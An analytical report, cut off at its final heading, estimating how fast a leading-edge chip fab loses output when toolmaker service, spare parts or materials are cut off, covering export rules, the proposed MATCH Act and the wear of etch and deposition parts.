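# How fast a leading-edge chip fab loses output when tool service and spare parts are cut off

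## How a leading-edge fab works and who keeps it running

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on thin disks of silicon called wafers. Leading-edge fabs, which use the newest chip processes in volume production, make the processors that train and run the most capable AI models. Their owners buy nearly all of their machines, called tools, from a handful of toolmakers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. For as long as the tools run, the owners depend on those toolmakers for maintenance engineers, spare parts, software and remote advice. If that support stopped, a fab would keep running at first, but its tools would stop working at different times and for different reasons. Output would fall at a speed that depends on which tools stopped first. Estimating that speed requires knowing what the tools do and who maintains them day to day.

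### A wafer's path through the fab

A chip consists of many patterned layers, and the fab builds each of them with roughly the same cycle of steps. The 2025 *Strategic report* from ASML, the Dutch company that builds most of the world's lithography machines, lists seven. A deposition tool lays a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer. A coating machine covers the film with photoresist, which is sensitive to light. A lithography scanner projects a reduced image of the layer's pattern onto the photoresist. The wafer then returns to the coating machine for baking and developing, which fix the pattern. An etching tool removes the unwanted film with reactive gases, an implanter may fire ions into the silicon to tune its electrical behavior, and a last tool strips off the remaining photoresist. Along the way, cleaning tools remove contamination, and inspection tools check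 for defects and confirm that the new layer lines up with the one beneath it.

EUV scanners, which only ASML makes, print the finest patterns using extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Immersion scanners use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Deep ultraviolet machines still print most layers, so a leading-edge fab needs both kinds. An immersion scanner can take over some EUV layers, but it may need several exposures to print a layer that an EUV scanner prints in one, with extra rounds of deposition and etching in between. This process, called multi-patterning, takes up extra tool time across the fab.

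A wafer goes through 500 to 1,200 steps, according to *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), by Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues, all engineers at Samsung. ASML says that turning a wafer into finished chips takes up to six months. At 1,000 steps in six months, a wafer goes through five or six steps a day and spends much of the remaining time waiting for a free tool. A working fab therefore holds months' worth of half-finished chips. Its shipments in the first weeks after losing support would come from wafers started long before, so they would be a poor guide to the state of the tools.

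Wafers also pass through the same machines repeatedly. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Politecnico di Milano and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, describes how these repeat visits and random equipment failures keep shifting the bottleneck, the group of tools with the least capacity relative to need. One broken etcher can hold up wafers at many different layers. Every step is required, so a fab that loses all its tools for one step makes no chips, even if 99 percent of its tools still work perfectly.

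### The toolmakers

Tools make up 70–80 percent of the $10–20 billion price of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the policy institute IAPS. A single tool costs from $5–10 million up to nearly $400 million for an EUV scanner, and making an advanced chip takes dozens of different kinds of tools.

Five companies together hold 80–85 percent of the market for chipmaking tools, according to a 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which gathered information from all five. The committee is part of the US Congress and studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

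| Toolmaker | Home country | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Most kinds, apart from scanners and the photoresist machines that work beside them |
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography scanners, with about 83 percent of that market |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition and cleaning |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Photoresist coating and developing, etching, deposition and cleaning |

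A fab buying a new etching or deposition tool can choose among several makers, and the Samsung engineers note that fabs often use tools from different makers for the same step. A fab with such a mix would keep part of its capacity if only one toolmaker withdrew. The other makers' spare parts would be much less useful, because a component for one company's etcher seldom fits another's. EUV lithography scanners come from only one company. Canon and Nikon also make scanners, but mostly for older kinds of chip.

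Smaller firms hold the remaining 15–20 percent of the market. Counting only the big five will miss some of a fab's dependencies, because a wafer has to go through every step, including those done on smaller firms' tools.

### Parts, materials and maintenance

The things a fab needs from outside run out in different ways, which affects any estimate of how long they will last. Process materials are the chemicals and gases the fab consumes in making wafers, such as photoresist or etching gas. Their use depends on the number of wafers, so a fab can make its stock last longer by starting fewer. Wearing parts are parts of the tool that normal running uses up, such as the rings that surround the wafer in an etching chamber. The fab replaces them on a schedule and knows roughly when it will need the next set. For both, a first estimate of how many weeks the stock will last is the stock on hand divided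 by weekly use.

A spare part, by contrast, replaces a component that has failed, such as a pump, a power supply or a circuit board, and nobody knows which one will fail next. An EUV scanner contains more than 100,000 parts, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House official who worked on export controls. No fab can stock a spare for every part. The toolmaker can come much closer because it holds one stock for many customers, and a part that any single fab needs once in ten years may leave the shared warehouse every month. ASML reports that it fills more than 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours from stocks near its customers' machines.

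Much of that stock is reused. In 2025, ASML reused 90 percent of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, and it has been moving repair work closer to the fabs. Failed modules are usually repaired and sent out again. A fab cut off from the toolmaker therefore loses repairs as well as its supply of spare parts, and its broken modules pile up on site.

Tools need both scheduled maintenance and repairs after unexpected failures. In scheduled maintenance, engineers stop a tool at a planned time to clean it, replace parts that wear out and recalibrate it. A fab under pressure can postpone this work to gain some running hours, at the risk of more failures later.

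A tool can also run without any fault and still make bad wafers. Parts age, and tools that do the same job start to perform differently. Bharadwaja H. and colleagues built a method to catch this by comparing sensor readings across a group of tools and scoring how far each tool has strayed from the rest. In the readings they show from one sensor, seven tools cluster together, three form a second cluster and the others sit apart singly. They used sensor readings because measuring the wafers themselves is slow and often destroys them, so fabs check only samples, at critical steps. Keeping tools matched is a large part of maintenance, and a fab that skimps on it may notice the problem only when its yield, the share of chips that work, starts to fall.

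### Who does the work

The fab's own technicians watch the alarms, run test wafers, and do the routine cleaning and part changes they are trained to do. The extent of their training varies by tool and by contract. ASML, for example, has centers in the Netherlands and Taiwan where it teaches customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines.

Field service engineers work beside them. They are employed by the toolmaker or a contractor and may be based at one site. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a working day of Edison Alameda, who supports EUV scanners in Chandler, Arizona. At seven in the morning, Alameda reads the night team's report on problems from the past 12 hours and sets priorities with the first-line engineers, who work on the machines in person. At eight, Alameda meets with the customer. When a scanner is down, the first-line engineers work on it in the fab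 while Alameda reviews its data remotely, coordinates the repair, and asks the customer for more time on the machine if the data justify it. Faults that the first-line engineers can't fix go to second-line engineers, who each specialize in a few modules. Alameda specializes in positioning, which covers the stages that carry the wafer and the mask. The job also includes planning scheduled maintenance.

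Support from beyond the site comes first from a regional network, then from a shared library of know-how to which colleagues in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe contribute. ASML also uses AI to predict failures and search its records, but says newer machines such as EUV scanners still rely heavily on human expertise.

Alameda says the local teams resolve about 95 percent of issues themselves. Those teams are ASML's own people in Arizona, working with ASML's software, documents and parts, so the figure doesn't show that a fab could run without ASML's help. It also comes from a company profile and doesn't account for how long each issue stopped a machine. A scanner with two issues a week would have about five a year that the local team could not solve, and those are likely to stop the machine for longer.

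On-site and remote support are separate services, and a fab can lose either or both. McGuire recalls that when US export rules restricted Americans from servicing tools at advanced Chinese fabs, US toolmakers halted both there.

### How large the service business is

The toolmakers' accounts give a rough idea of how much servicing the machines need. Around 10,000 of ASML's more than 44,000 employees work in customer support. ASML's *Financial performance* shows €8.2 billion in sales of service and field options (upgrades to machines already in use) for 2025, a quarter of total sales, and about €4.0 billion in costs to deliver them. The share rose to 30 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when ASML took in €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion from managing installed machines (ASML, 2026).

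Companies that make etching and deposition tools earn a similar or higher share of their revenue from customer support. Lam Research (2026) earned $2.1 billion of its $5.8 billion in revenue this way in the quarter to March 2026, or 36 percent. Futurum Group's *Applied Materials Q4 FY 2025 Results Emphasize AI-Focused Mix* reports $1.6 billion of $6.8 billion for Applied Materials in the last quarter of its 2025 fiscal year, a little under 25 percent.

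All these numbers overstate revenue from upkeep alone. ASML's include upgrades that make a working scanner faster, which the company names as one reason for the growth in 2025. Lam's include new machines of older types. Applied Materials counted its equipment for smaller, 200 mm wafers under services until fiscal 2026. Futurum Group's *Lam Research Q2 FY 2026 Highlights AI-Driven Demand and Packaging Gains* puts Lam's support revenue for calendar 2025 at $7.2 billion and its installed base at more than 100,000 chambers, the sealed spaces where tools treat wafers. That is roughly $70,000 per chamber per year, an upper limit on what customers pay Lam on average for upkeep. A leading-edge chamber probably costs more than the average to maintain, since the count includes old and lightly used ones.

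Customers pay because a stopped machine would cost them more. ASML puts that cost at thousands of euros per minute. At €2,000 a minute, a ten-hour repair costs €1.2 million in lost production.

### Availability, and what a missing part does to it

Availability is the share of time in which a tool is fit to process wafers. For failures and repairs it depends on two averages, the mean time between failures (MTBF), counted in running hours, and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

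Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A hypothetical tool that runs 190 hours between failures and needs 10 hours for each repair has an availability of 190 / 200, or 95 percent. Eight hours of scheduled maintenance a week would lower that to about 90 percent.

The ten hours of repair cover finding the fault, fetching the part from nearby, fitting it and testing the tool. If every repair had to wait a day for its part, the mean time to repair would rise to 34 hours and availability would drop to 85 percent. With a two-week wait, availability would drop to 35 percent. If the part never comes, the tool stays idle, even if everything else in it works.

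The fab's people can fix most failures with what they have. If one failure in 20 needs a part or skill that has become unobtainable, the tool will on average run for 20 stretches of 190 hours, with 19 repairs between them, before it stops for good. That is 3,990 hours, or about five and a half months. Throughout that time its log would show the usual 95 percent uptime, with no gradual decline to warn anyone. How long a given tool lasts could vary widely, and there is a one-in-20 chance that the first failure, about eight days in, is one the fab cannot fix. The average also depends heavily on the share of failures that the fab cannot fix. If that share is one in five, the tool lasts about six weeks.

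## Specifying what is cut off

How long a tool lasts without outside help depends on the share of its failures that the fab can't fix, and that share depends on which help has stopped. A fab in Shanghai might lose Lam Research's engineers but keep ASML's. A naval blockade could also cut off materials, and a fab behind one might run out of photoresist before any of its scanners broke. The first step in an estimate is therefore to specify which support stops, for which tools, and with how much warning.

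### Six channels of support

Support reaches a fab through six channels. A law or a war can close some of them and leave others open.

- Engineers on site include the full-time staff whom ASML and Tokyo Electron keep at customers' fabs, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.
- Remote diagnosis needs a data connection and the toolmaker's consent, but nobody has to cross a border.
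- Software and licenses include updates, diagnostic programs and permission to use them. The software already on a tool will usually keep running. Losing this channel matters more once a license expires, or once a new part needs the toolmaker's software to set it up.
- Spare parts and wearing parts come from the toolmaker or directly from its suppliers. The laser in an immersion scanner, for example, may come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from the Japanese company Gigaphoton.
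- Return of modules for refurbishment requires goods to cross the border in both directions. A fab that can receive parts but not send any back is a drain on the toolmaker's shared stock.
- Process materials come mainly from chemical and gas companies. They can keep arriving after every toolmaker has left.

### Three levels of cut-off

Three levels of cutoff cover most of the cases that matter. In an American withdrawal, US toolmakers stop all support while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers continue theirs. In a toolmaker withdrawal, every foreign toolmaker stops support, but the fab can still buy chemicals, gases and ordinary industrial goods abroad. In physical isolation, no goods or people can get in.

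| Channel | American withdrawal | Toolmaker withdrawal | Physical isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers on site | Stops for American tools | Stops | Stops |
| Remote diagnosis | Stops for American tools | Stops | Stops |
| Software and licenses | Stops for American tools | Stops | Stops |
| Spare and wearing parts | Stops for American tools | Stops, apart from local or unofficial sources | Stops, apart from local sources |
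| Return of modules | Stops for American tools | Stops | Stops |
| Process materials | Mostly continues | Continues | Stops, apart from local sources |

Some cases fall between the levels. ASML's scanners contain American components, so the US government could in principle cut off support for those too. It has so far let ASML keep servicing its scanners in China, so "American withdrawal" here means only the loss of the American companies' own support. Physical isolation is milder when a blockaded fab is still in its owner's hands, because staff could send data to ASML and follow an engineer's instructions over a video call. A captured fab probably could not get this help, even if a nearby port were open. An estimate for a blockaded fab should therefore specify whether its data connection still works.

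The choice of level can greatly change the answer. Suppose 12 of a fab's 20 etchers are American and eight are Japanese, and all of them can do the same steps. After an American withdrawal, etching capacity could fall to 40 percent, but Japanese support would keep it from falling much further. After a toolmaker withdrawal, which would end support for both groups of etchers, capacity could fall to zero.

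### What US, Dutch and Japanese rules allow

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licenses to send American items to advanced Chinese fabs and for Americans to do work that helps those fabs make chips. The rules, published on October 7 of that year, defined an advanced fab as one that makes logic chips of the 16/14 nm generation or newer, DRAM memory at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. The department said it would presume denial of licenses for Chinese-owned fabs.

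The rules cover goods, software and know-how as well as visits, so they cut off every form of support that an American toolmaker controls. But they apply fab by fab, so a Chinese company can still get American help at a plant that makes older chips. That leaves it with parts and trained people close to the fab that has lost support. Moving American parts to that fab would break the rules, but an estimate has to allow for the possibility.

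The department can also require a license to serve a particular customer by writing to individual suppliers, without publishing a rule. In April 2026, it used such letters to restrict toolmakers' supplies to Hua Hong, one of China's largest contract chipmakers. A letter binds only the companies that receive it. It can also come without warning, leaving the fab with only the parts it already has in stock.

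Foreign companies own several large fabs in China, including Samsung's in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Wuxi and TSMC's in Nanjing. These fabs need US permission to receive American tools and parts. They used to hold open-ended authorizations, but the Commerce Department ended those at the end of 2025 and issued licenses for 2026 instead. If the department let a license lapse, the fab would lose its American suppliers, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could continue to serve it.

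The Netherlands and Japan let their companies service tools in Chinese fabs even where they would no longer allow the sale of the same tools, as ChinaTalk explains. This includes lithography, deposition and etching tools in fabs known to make advanced chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, notes that the Netherlands has limited exports of some deep ultraviolet machines since 2023, and that ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China. Chinese experience can therefore show how a fab copes without American service, but not how long an EUV scanner runs without ASML.

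### What the MATCH Act would change

A bipartisan bill before the US Congress, introduced in April 2026, would move many Chinese fabs from an American withdrawal toward a toolmaker withdrawal. The March 27 draft of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, contains two overlapping sets of controls.

Countrywide controls would stop the sale and servicing of "covered" equipment anywhere in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Equipment is covered if none of these countries makes a comparable product in high volume. At a minimum, covered equipment includes all immersion scanners, cryogenic etchers (which work at very low temperatures), cobalt deposition tools, and the deposition and etching tools that make vertical connections through a chip. It also includes everything that already needs a license for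 export to any of these countries.

Facility controls apply to Huawei, Hua Hong, the contract chipmaker SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese toolmaker, along with their affiliates and joint-venture partners. They also apply to other fabs in China that make advanced chips, except existing fabs that a foreign company owns and operates. At these sites, the controls cover all tools within US reach, however old.

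Existing foreign-owned fabs are also exempt from the countrywide controls while they remain foreign-owned. If the Chinese government seized one, the fab would lose both exemptions.

The draft defines servicing broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, refurbishing, diagnosis, software and firmware updates, training, process adjustments and maintenance advice, whether remote or in person. This definition covers four of the six channels: engineers, remote diagnosis, software and refurbishment. Parts fall under the export controls instead, because the draft covers components as well as complete tools.

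ChinaTalk considers the language too vague to tell whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers for ASML's scanners. The House draft seems clearer than that. It would block all "applicable items" from reaching a covered facility, whoever sells them, and a laser with American content or American-made chips would qualify. It is unclear how strictly the US government would enforce this against a Japanese supplier.

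The same phrase could also cover process materials, because an applicable item is anything the US government controls or could bring under its control, not just tools. If officials enforced it to the letter, an SMIC fab could also lose some chemicals and gases, leaving it somewhere between a toolmaker withdrawal and physical isolation.

### The 150-day period

The draft gives US officials 60 days after enactment to list the covered tools and facilities, and 150 days to persuade allied governments to adopt matching controls. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. If a country still hadn't acted, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself.

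It would do so mainly through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Existing US rules exempt many foreign goods that contain only small amounts of American content, but the draft sets the threshold at zero. It also covers any product containing a chip presumably made with American technology, which includes nearly every modern tool. A company that defied the rule could face fines, asset seizures and the loss of access to American technology, according to ChinaTalk.

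The delay matters because fabs can use it to stock up. A fab that normally holds three months' supply of a wearing part, and buys at twice its usual rate during the 150 days, will have about eight months' supply when the cut-off begins, or about 11 with the full extension. The draft requires officials who want the extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. Spare parts are harder to stockpile because failures are hard to predict and the toolmaker may not have enough to sell.

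### Servicing in the House and Senate versions

Accounts differ on whether the two chambers treat servicing alike. ChinaTalk calls the two versions identical in substance, but says the Senate's puts more weight on incentives for allies and the House's more on compelling them. That seems right for the bills as first drafted. The Senate sponsors' summary in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes the same two sets of controls as the House bill, and both sets cover servicing. It also lists the same five Chinese chipmakers, the same 150-day period for allies and the same fallback.

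The Senate summary describes a prohibition on service, while the House draft requires a license and adds a "policy of denial", meaning officials would normally refuse to grant one. The two have much the same effect in practice, as long as the policy of denial stays in the text.

The outright ban on servicing may have been dropped by December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators softened the rules so that companies such as ASML would instead need US permission to service restricted tools in China. This account comes from a small outlet, and the effect would depend on how officials judged applications. Covered fabs would face a toolmaker withdrawal if officials refused nearly all applications, but would lose much less if officials approved routine maintenance and refused only upgrades. The administration could also change its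 approach from year to year without a change in the law.

### Progress through Congress

Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes a move in July to add three export-control measures to the defense bill. The House approved its version on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

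On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in the combined package. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that the package's text was expected within days. As of December 4, 2026, the MATCH Act was close to passage but not yet law. If the president signed it on December 31 with the original deadlines, the 150 days would end on May 30, 2027, and a full extension would last until August 28.

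### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. Stanciuc reports that its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" in November. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed. Both remarks appear in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in playing up the quarrel, but they fit the ministry's statement.

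The Netherlands also has money at stake. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. The bill's sponsors reply that American companies have already given up this business and that foreign competitors have taken it.

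These objections matter to the estimate because they affect which level of cut-off would occur. According to ChinaTalk, in 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to resume work, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ASML would find it harder to defy such an order because its machines depend on American technology. But a compromise that let it keep supplying some parts or servicing some tools is quite possible. China might also respond. Its government issued rules in April 2026 that provide for countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach.

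### Using a forecast at the wrong level

A common error is to apply a forecast made for one level of cut-off to another. Advanced Chinese fabs went on making chips after the American withdrawal of 2022, but they kept their Dutch and Japanese support and had no EUV scanners to maintain. Their continued production therefore doesn't show that a fab can manage without foreign service.

ChinaTalk cites experts who expect advanced tools in Chinese fabs to be inoperable within a year of losing ASML's and Tokyo Electron's service. That forecast is for something close to a toolmaker withdrawal. It is probably too pessimistic if applied to a law under which ASML could still get licenses for routine work. It may be too optimistic for a blockaded fab, which could run out of process materials long before its tools fail.

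A usable specification might read: "All foreign toolmakers stop all support on one day, without warning, at a fab with EUV scanners. Imports of process materials continue, and the fab keeps its own staff and the parts it has in stock." Changing any part of this requires a new estimate. For instance, 150 days' warning would require a new count of the wearing parts in stock, and if material imports stop too, shortages of photoresist and gases may limit output before tool failures do.

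## Etch, deposition and inspection tools and the materials they consume

If toolmakers withdrew, chemicals and gases would keep arriving, and the first trouble outside lithography would probably come from the etchers, because etching wears away the inside of the machine along with the film on the wafer. Some parts last less than two weeks. If the fab were physically isolated, it would also use up its process materials, some of which it stocks for only a few weeks.

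### Wearing parts in an etch chamber

An etch chamber is a vacuum vessel that treats one wafer at a time. The tool lets in a gas, often containing fluorine or chlorine, and applies radio-frequency (RF) power to turn it into a plasma, a mixture of electrons, ions and reactive fragments. An electric field pulls the ions down onto the wafer, where they help the fragments remove the exposed film. The plasma also wears away the surrounding parts, so engineers measure wear in RF hours, the number of hours the plasma has been on. A chamber with the plasma on 60 percent of the time adds about 100 RF hours a week.

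The edge ring, or focus ring, usually wears out fastest. It surrounds the wafer and extends its surface outward, so ions and gas reach the rim the same way they reach the center. Wang, Lee and colleagues explain in *Erosion of Focus Rings in Capacitively Coupled Plasma Etching Reactors* that ions erode the ring and that fabs replace it during scheduled maintenance, once the tool drifts out of specification. Fabs replace silicon rings every 10 to 12 days and silicon carbide rings every 15 to 20 days, according to TheElec, a Korean trade publication. Rings in gentler processes probably last longer. Notebookcheck, a consumer technology site, says Lam Research's chambers need monthly maintenance.

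A hypothetical fab with 500 chambers that replaces the ring in each chamber every 15 days uses 1,000 rings a month. If it has 3,000 in stock when deliveries stop, it installs the last one on day 90, and by day 105 the ring in every chamber is overdue for replacement.

The chambers would still run after that, but they would make fewer good chips. Ions pick up speed in the sheath, a thin layer between the plasma and the surfaces below it. If the sheath is thinner over the ring than over the wafer, it curves at the wafer's edge, so ions there arrive at a tilt and cut slanted holes. In a simulation in *Consequences of low bias frequencies in inductively coupled plasmas* (Litch, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the sheath thinned from 0.95 cm above the wafer to 0.19 cm at the edge of the ring. Erosion lowers the ring and changes the sheath's curve. The damage begins in the outermost few millimeters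 of the wafer. The outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer hold 4 percent of its area, and the outer 10 mm hold 13 percent. A fab short of rings might accept such losses for a while, and some newer tools can raise the ring to make up for wear.

Other parts wear more slowly, including the liners (removable sleeves that protect the chamber walls), the showerhead (a perforated plate that spreads gas over the wafer) and the ceramic window that lets the RF power in. By-products build up on all of them, and the plasma erodes their coatings. Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning* distinguishes dry cleaning, which can be as simple as running an oxygen plasma for 20 to 30 minutes every 10 RF hours, from wet cleaning, in which technicians open the chamber. Wet cleans are often hundreds of RF hours apart.

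Skill can lengthen the time between cleans. The toolmaker SPTS (2021) describes how better cleaning and a redesigned sensor raised it from 200 RF hours to 550–600 at Skyworks, which makes radio chips. At 100 RF hours a week, that is an increase from two weeks to almost six. However, Skyworks had the toolmaker's help, and its product was much less demanding to etch than an AI chip.

Technicians often swap in a clean set of liners and send the dirty set out for washing. UCT, which cleans chamber parts, says used parts ideally go back to the fab after cleaning. A fab with a cleaning shop nearby can therefore keep reusing its liners after the toolmaker leaves, until their coatings wear out.

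Some schedules also replace parts before wear affects the process. Engineers who ran a gas distribution plate from 500 to 1,200 RF hours found that its worn holes let gas through up to 400 percent more easily, but the etch rate, uniformity and particle counts stayed the same. A leading-edge process would probably tolerate less wear. Applied Materials warns that at the 10 nm generation, even slight differences in the depth or width of an etched feature can ruin a chip.

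The electrostatic chuck holds the wafer in place with electric charge, while helium flowing behind the wafer carries away heat. According to Greene Tweed's *Best Practices for Protecting & Extending the Life of Electrostatic Chucks* (2024), the chuck fails when plasma enters the gap beside it, eats away the epoxy seal and reaches the copper and plastic layers inside. The chuck then sheds particles, arcs or loses its grip on the wafer. One of the company's customers was replacing chucks after about 4,500 RF hours, or roughly ten months at 100 RF hours a week. Losing a chuck costs $25,000 to $80,000, plus the downtime.

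Greene Tweed says its seal extended that life to as much as 45,000 RF hours, but it sells the seal and is describing a single customer. GMT8 Press says fabs replace ordinary chucks made by the Japanese company Toto every year, though its article is a repost of uncertain origin. TechInsights' *Ceramic Electrostatic Chucks* (2023) attributes part of the growth in chuck sales to high replacement rates in etching. The memory maker YMTC needed to replace chucks, among other parts, after Lam Research withdrew, according to Che's *China’s top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties with domestic supplier*.

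Chucks would run out more gradually than edge rings, because the ones in use differ in age. If 500 chucks each last 45 weeks, about 11 wear out every week. Once the spares are gone, the fab loses about 11 chambers a week and has lost half of them after about five months.

### Generators, pumps, valves and robots

An etcher also depends on components that fail unpredictably. Few figures on how long they last are public, so the lifetimes here are rough engineering estimates.

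- RF generators supply the power for the plasma, and a matching circuit adjusts itself so that the plasma absorbs it. Heat and repeated switching age the transistors and capacitors. A generator may run for five to ten years between failures.
- Vacuum pumps remove the used gas. Corrosive gases attack them, powder builds up inside and bearings wear. Many need an overhaul every one to five years, but pumps on dusty deposition processes can clog within months.
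- Valves control the gas flow and the pressure. A door valve also opens for every wafer, which can mean more than 100,000 times a year. Technicians replace its seals during scheduled maintenance, while the valve itself may last for years.
- Wafer robots carry wafers between the chambers. Their belts and bearings wear over several years, and the pads that touch the wafer wear sooner. One robot usually serves several chambers, so its failure stops them all.

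A large fab will have early failures even if its parts last a long time on average. If 500 chambers each have one generator that runs for ten years on average, about one generator fails every week. Twenty spares would last about five months. Over the following year, the fab would lose about 10 percent of its chambers unless it could repair the generators itself.

Fabs try to predict such failures. *Predicting Time-to-Failure of Plasma Etching Equipment using Machine Learning* (2019) describes a shift toward forecasting breakdowns from data, instead of running parts until they fail or replacing them on fixed dates. A good forecast would help a fab cut off from supplies decide which chamber should get its last spare pump. It would also let technicians remove a part before its failure damages others.

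### Deposition, polishing, photoresist and cleaning tools

Deposition chambers have many of the same parts as etchers, but their main problem is the film that builds up on the walls. The tool removes it with fluorine, which often comes from a separate plasma source. The source's protective coating also wears out and can then release aluminum fluoride particles, according to Advanced Energy, which makes such sources. The heated pedestals under the wafer wear out too, although Watlow's *Equipment Refurbishment Opportunities* says specialists can refurbish many of them. DuPont's *Extending Lifetime of Critical Seals in HDPCVD Processes* calls rubber seals a weak link in deposition tools because technicians have to replace them during scheduled maintenance. Watlow and DuPont are each describing a market they sell to.

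Atomic layer deposition builds a film in repeated cycles, each adding less than one layer of atoms. The tool's gas valves open and close in every cycle and can make millions of movements in a few months. ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, supplies parts as complete kits that it has already cleaned, repaired and tested, according to its *A strategic engine for growth and innovation*. A fab that loses ASM's support must do that work itself or find someone else to do it.

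Polishing tools press the wafer against a rotating pad while slurry, a liquid containing fine abrasive particles, flows between them. A pad lasts perhaps several hundred to 2,000 wafers, which a busy tool can process in a few days. The diamond disks that keep the pad rough and the rings that hold the wafer last somewhat longer. Pads come mainly from materials companies, so they would probably keep arriving if toolmakers withdrew but stop if the fab were physically isolated.

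Coater-developers, which apply and develop the photoresist, have pumps, nozzles and filters that can clog or contaminate the resist, and many of the filters need changing every few months. Their hot plates also need precise calibration, since a small temperature error changes the width of the printed lines. A coater-developer usually connects directly to a scanner, so a fault in the coater-developer can leave the far more expensive scanner idle.

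Cleaning tools use acids, solvents and very pure water, which wear out seals, pumps and filters. Many of these parts are simpler than those in an etcher, so local firms have a better chance of making them. But a poor seal or filter can contaminate every wafer the tool cleans with metal or particles.

### Why a part that fits can still ruin wafers

A copied part may have the right shape but the wrong electrical properties. Wang and colleagues simulated this by changing only the dielectric constant of an edge ring, a measure of how much charge its material can store. At a value of 2, ions struck the middle and outer parts of the ring with energies of 30 to 180 electronvolts. At 100, the range was 120 to 380 electronvolts, so the ring eroded faster. However, the lower value tilted the ions' paths more at the edge of the wafer, where the tilt reached 15 degrees. Most of the effect came from the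 material beneath the ring's surface. A supplier could therefore copy a ring's shape and surface correctly and still spoil the outer chips on every wafer.

A substitute material may also shed particles. TheElec reports that Samsung tried rings made of boron carbide, which is harder than silicon carbide and should last longer, but found particles on their surfaces. SK Hynix had considered the same material but shelved it because of the expected cost. Both companies have large engineering teams and had normal access to suppliers, so a cut-off fab is unlikely to switch materials quickly.

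Particles can ruin wafers even when every part in the tool is genuine. Bhagvat, Cusack and Anderson (1997), in *Microcontamination control in a Lam 4400 plasma etcher*, traced particles to fluorine plasma reacting with aluminum chamber parts. The particles blocked the etching in places, and the fab had to scrap up to 2.5 percent of wafers. The chamber also needed cleaning after fewer than 500 wafers. Process changes eventually cut the particle defects by a factor of 15. Features on today's chips are far smaller than on that one, so smaller particles can ruin them.

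How a part is installed also matters. Lam Research, which sells a maintenance robot called Dextro, claims that technicians make errors of up to 5 percent when they tighten certain bolts by hand, according to The Robot Report. Such errors can change the chamber's temperature enough to lower yield or take the tool out of production. Experienced field service engineers know which bolts these are. Lam has a product to promote, but ASM also warns that placing a part slightly off position can affect yield.

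Even a sound, correctly installed new part changes the chemistry of the chamber. Its fresh surfaces absorb or react with fragments of the gas, so the etch rate drifts until the surfaces reach a steady state. Technicians therefore condition the chamber by running plasma or test wafers before they return it to production. One yttrium-based coating needs up to 12 hours of pretreatment. *Plasma Wall Interactions and Recombination Coefficients Measurement* found that a short plasma treatment reduced the drift for a related coating by removing fluorine from its surface. Drift also occurs during normal operation. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) uses data from wafers etched one after another in groups of ten, with no chamber clean between wafers, and the results changed along the sequence.

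The fab must then match the chamber to the others that do the same step. Comparing sensor readings helps, but Bharadwaja H. and colleagues note that a chamber can have a few hundred sensors, and that its feedback controls make the readings hard to interpret. For example, if a valve opens further to hold the pressure steady, the pressure reading looks normal while the valve wears out.

Returning a chamber to production after such work is called requalification. Technicians check for leaks, run bare wafers to count particles, and measure how evenly the chamber etches. They then process a few product wafers and compare them with wafers from a good chamber. For a familiar part, requalification may take from hours to a day or two.

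Evaluating a part from a new supplier can take months. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, says its client took months to evaluate new chuck coatings until Exponent designed a test that took days. A quick test can rule out a bad coating, but the fab can't tell whether a coating that passes lowers yield until chips are finished, up to six months later. The fab might have to use the part widely before then.

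### Inspection and measurement

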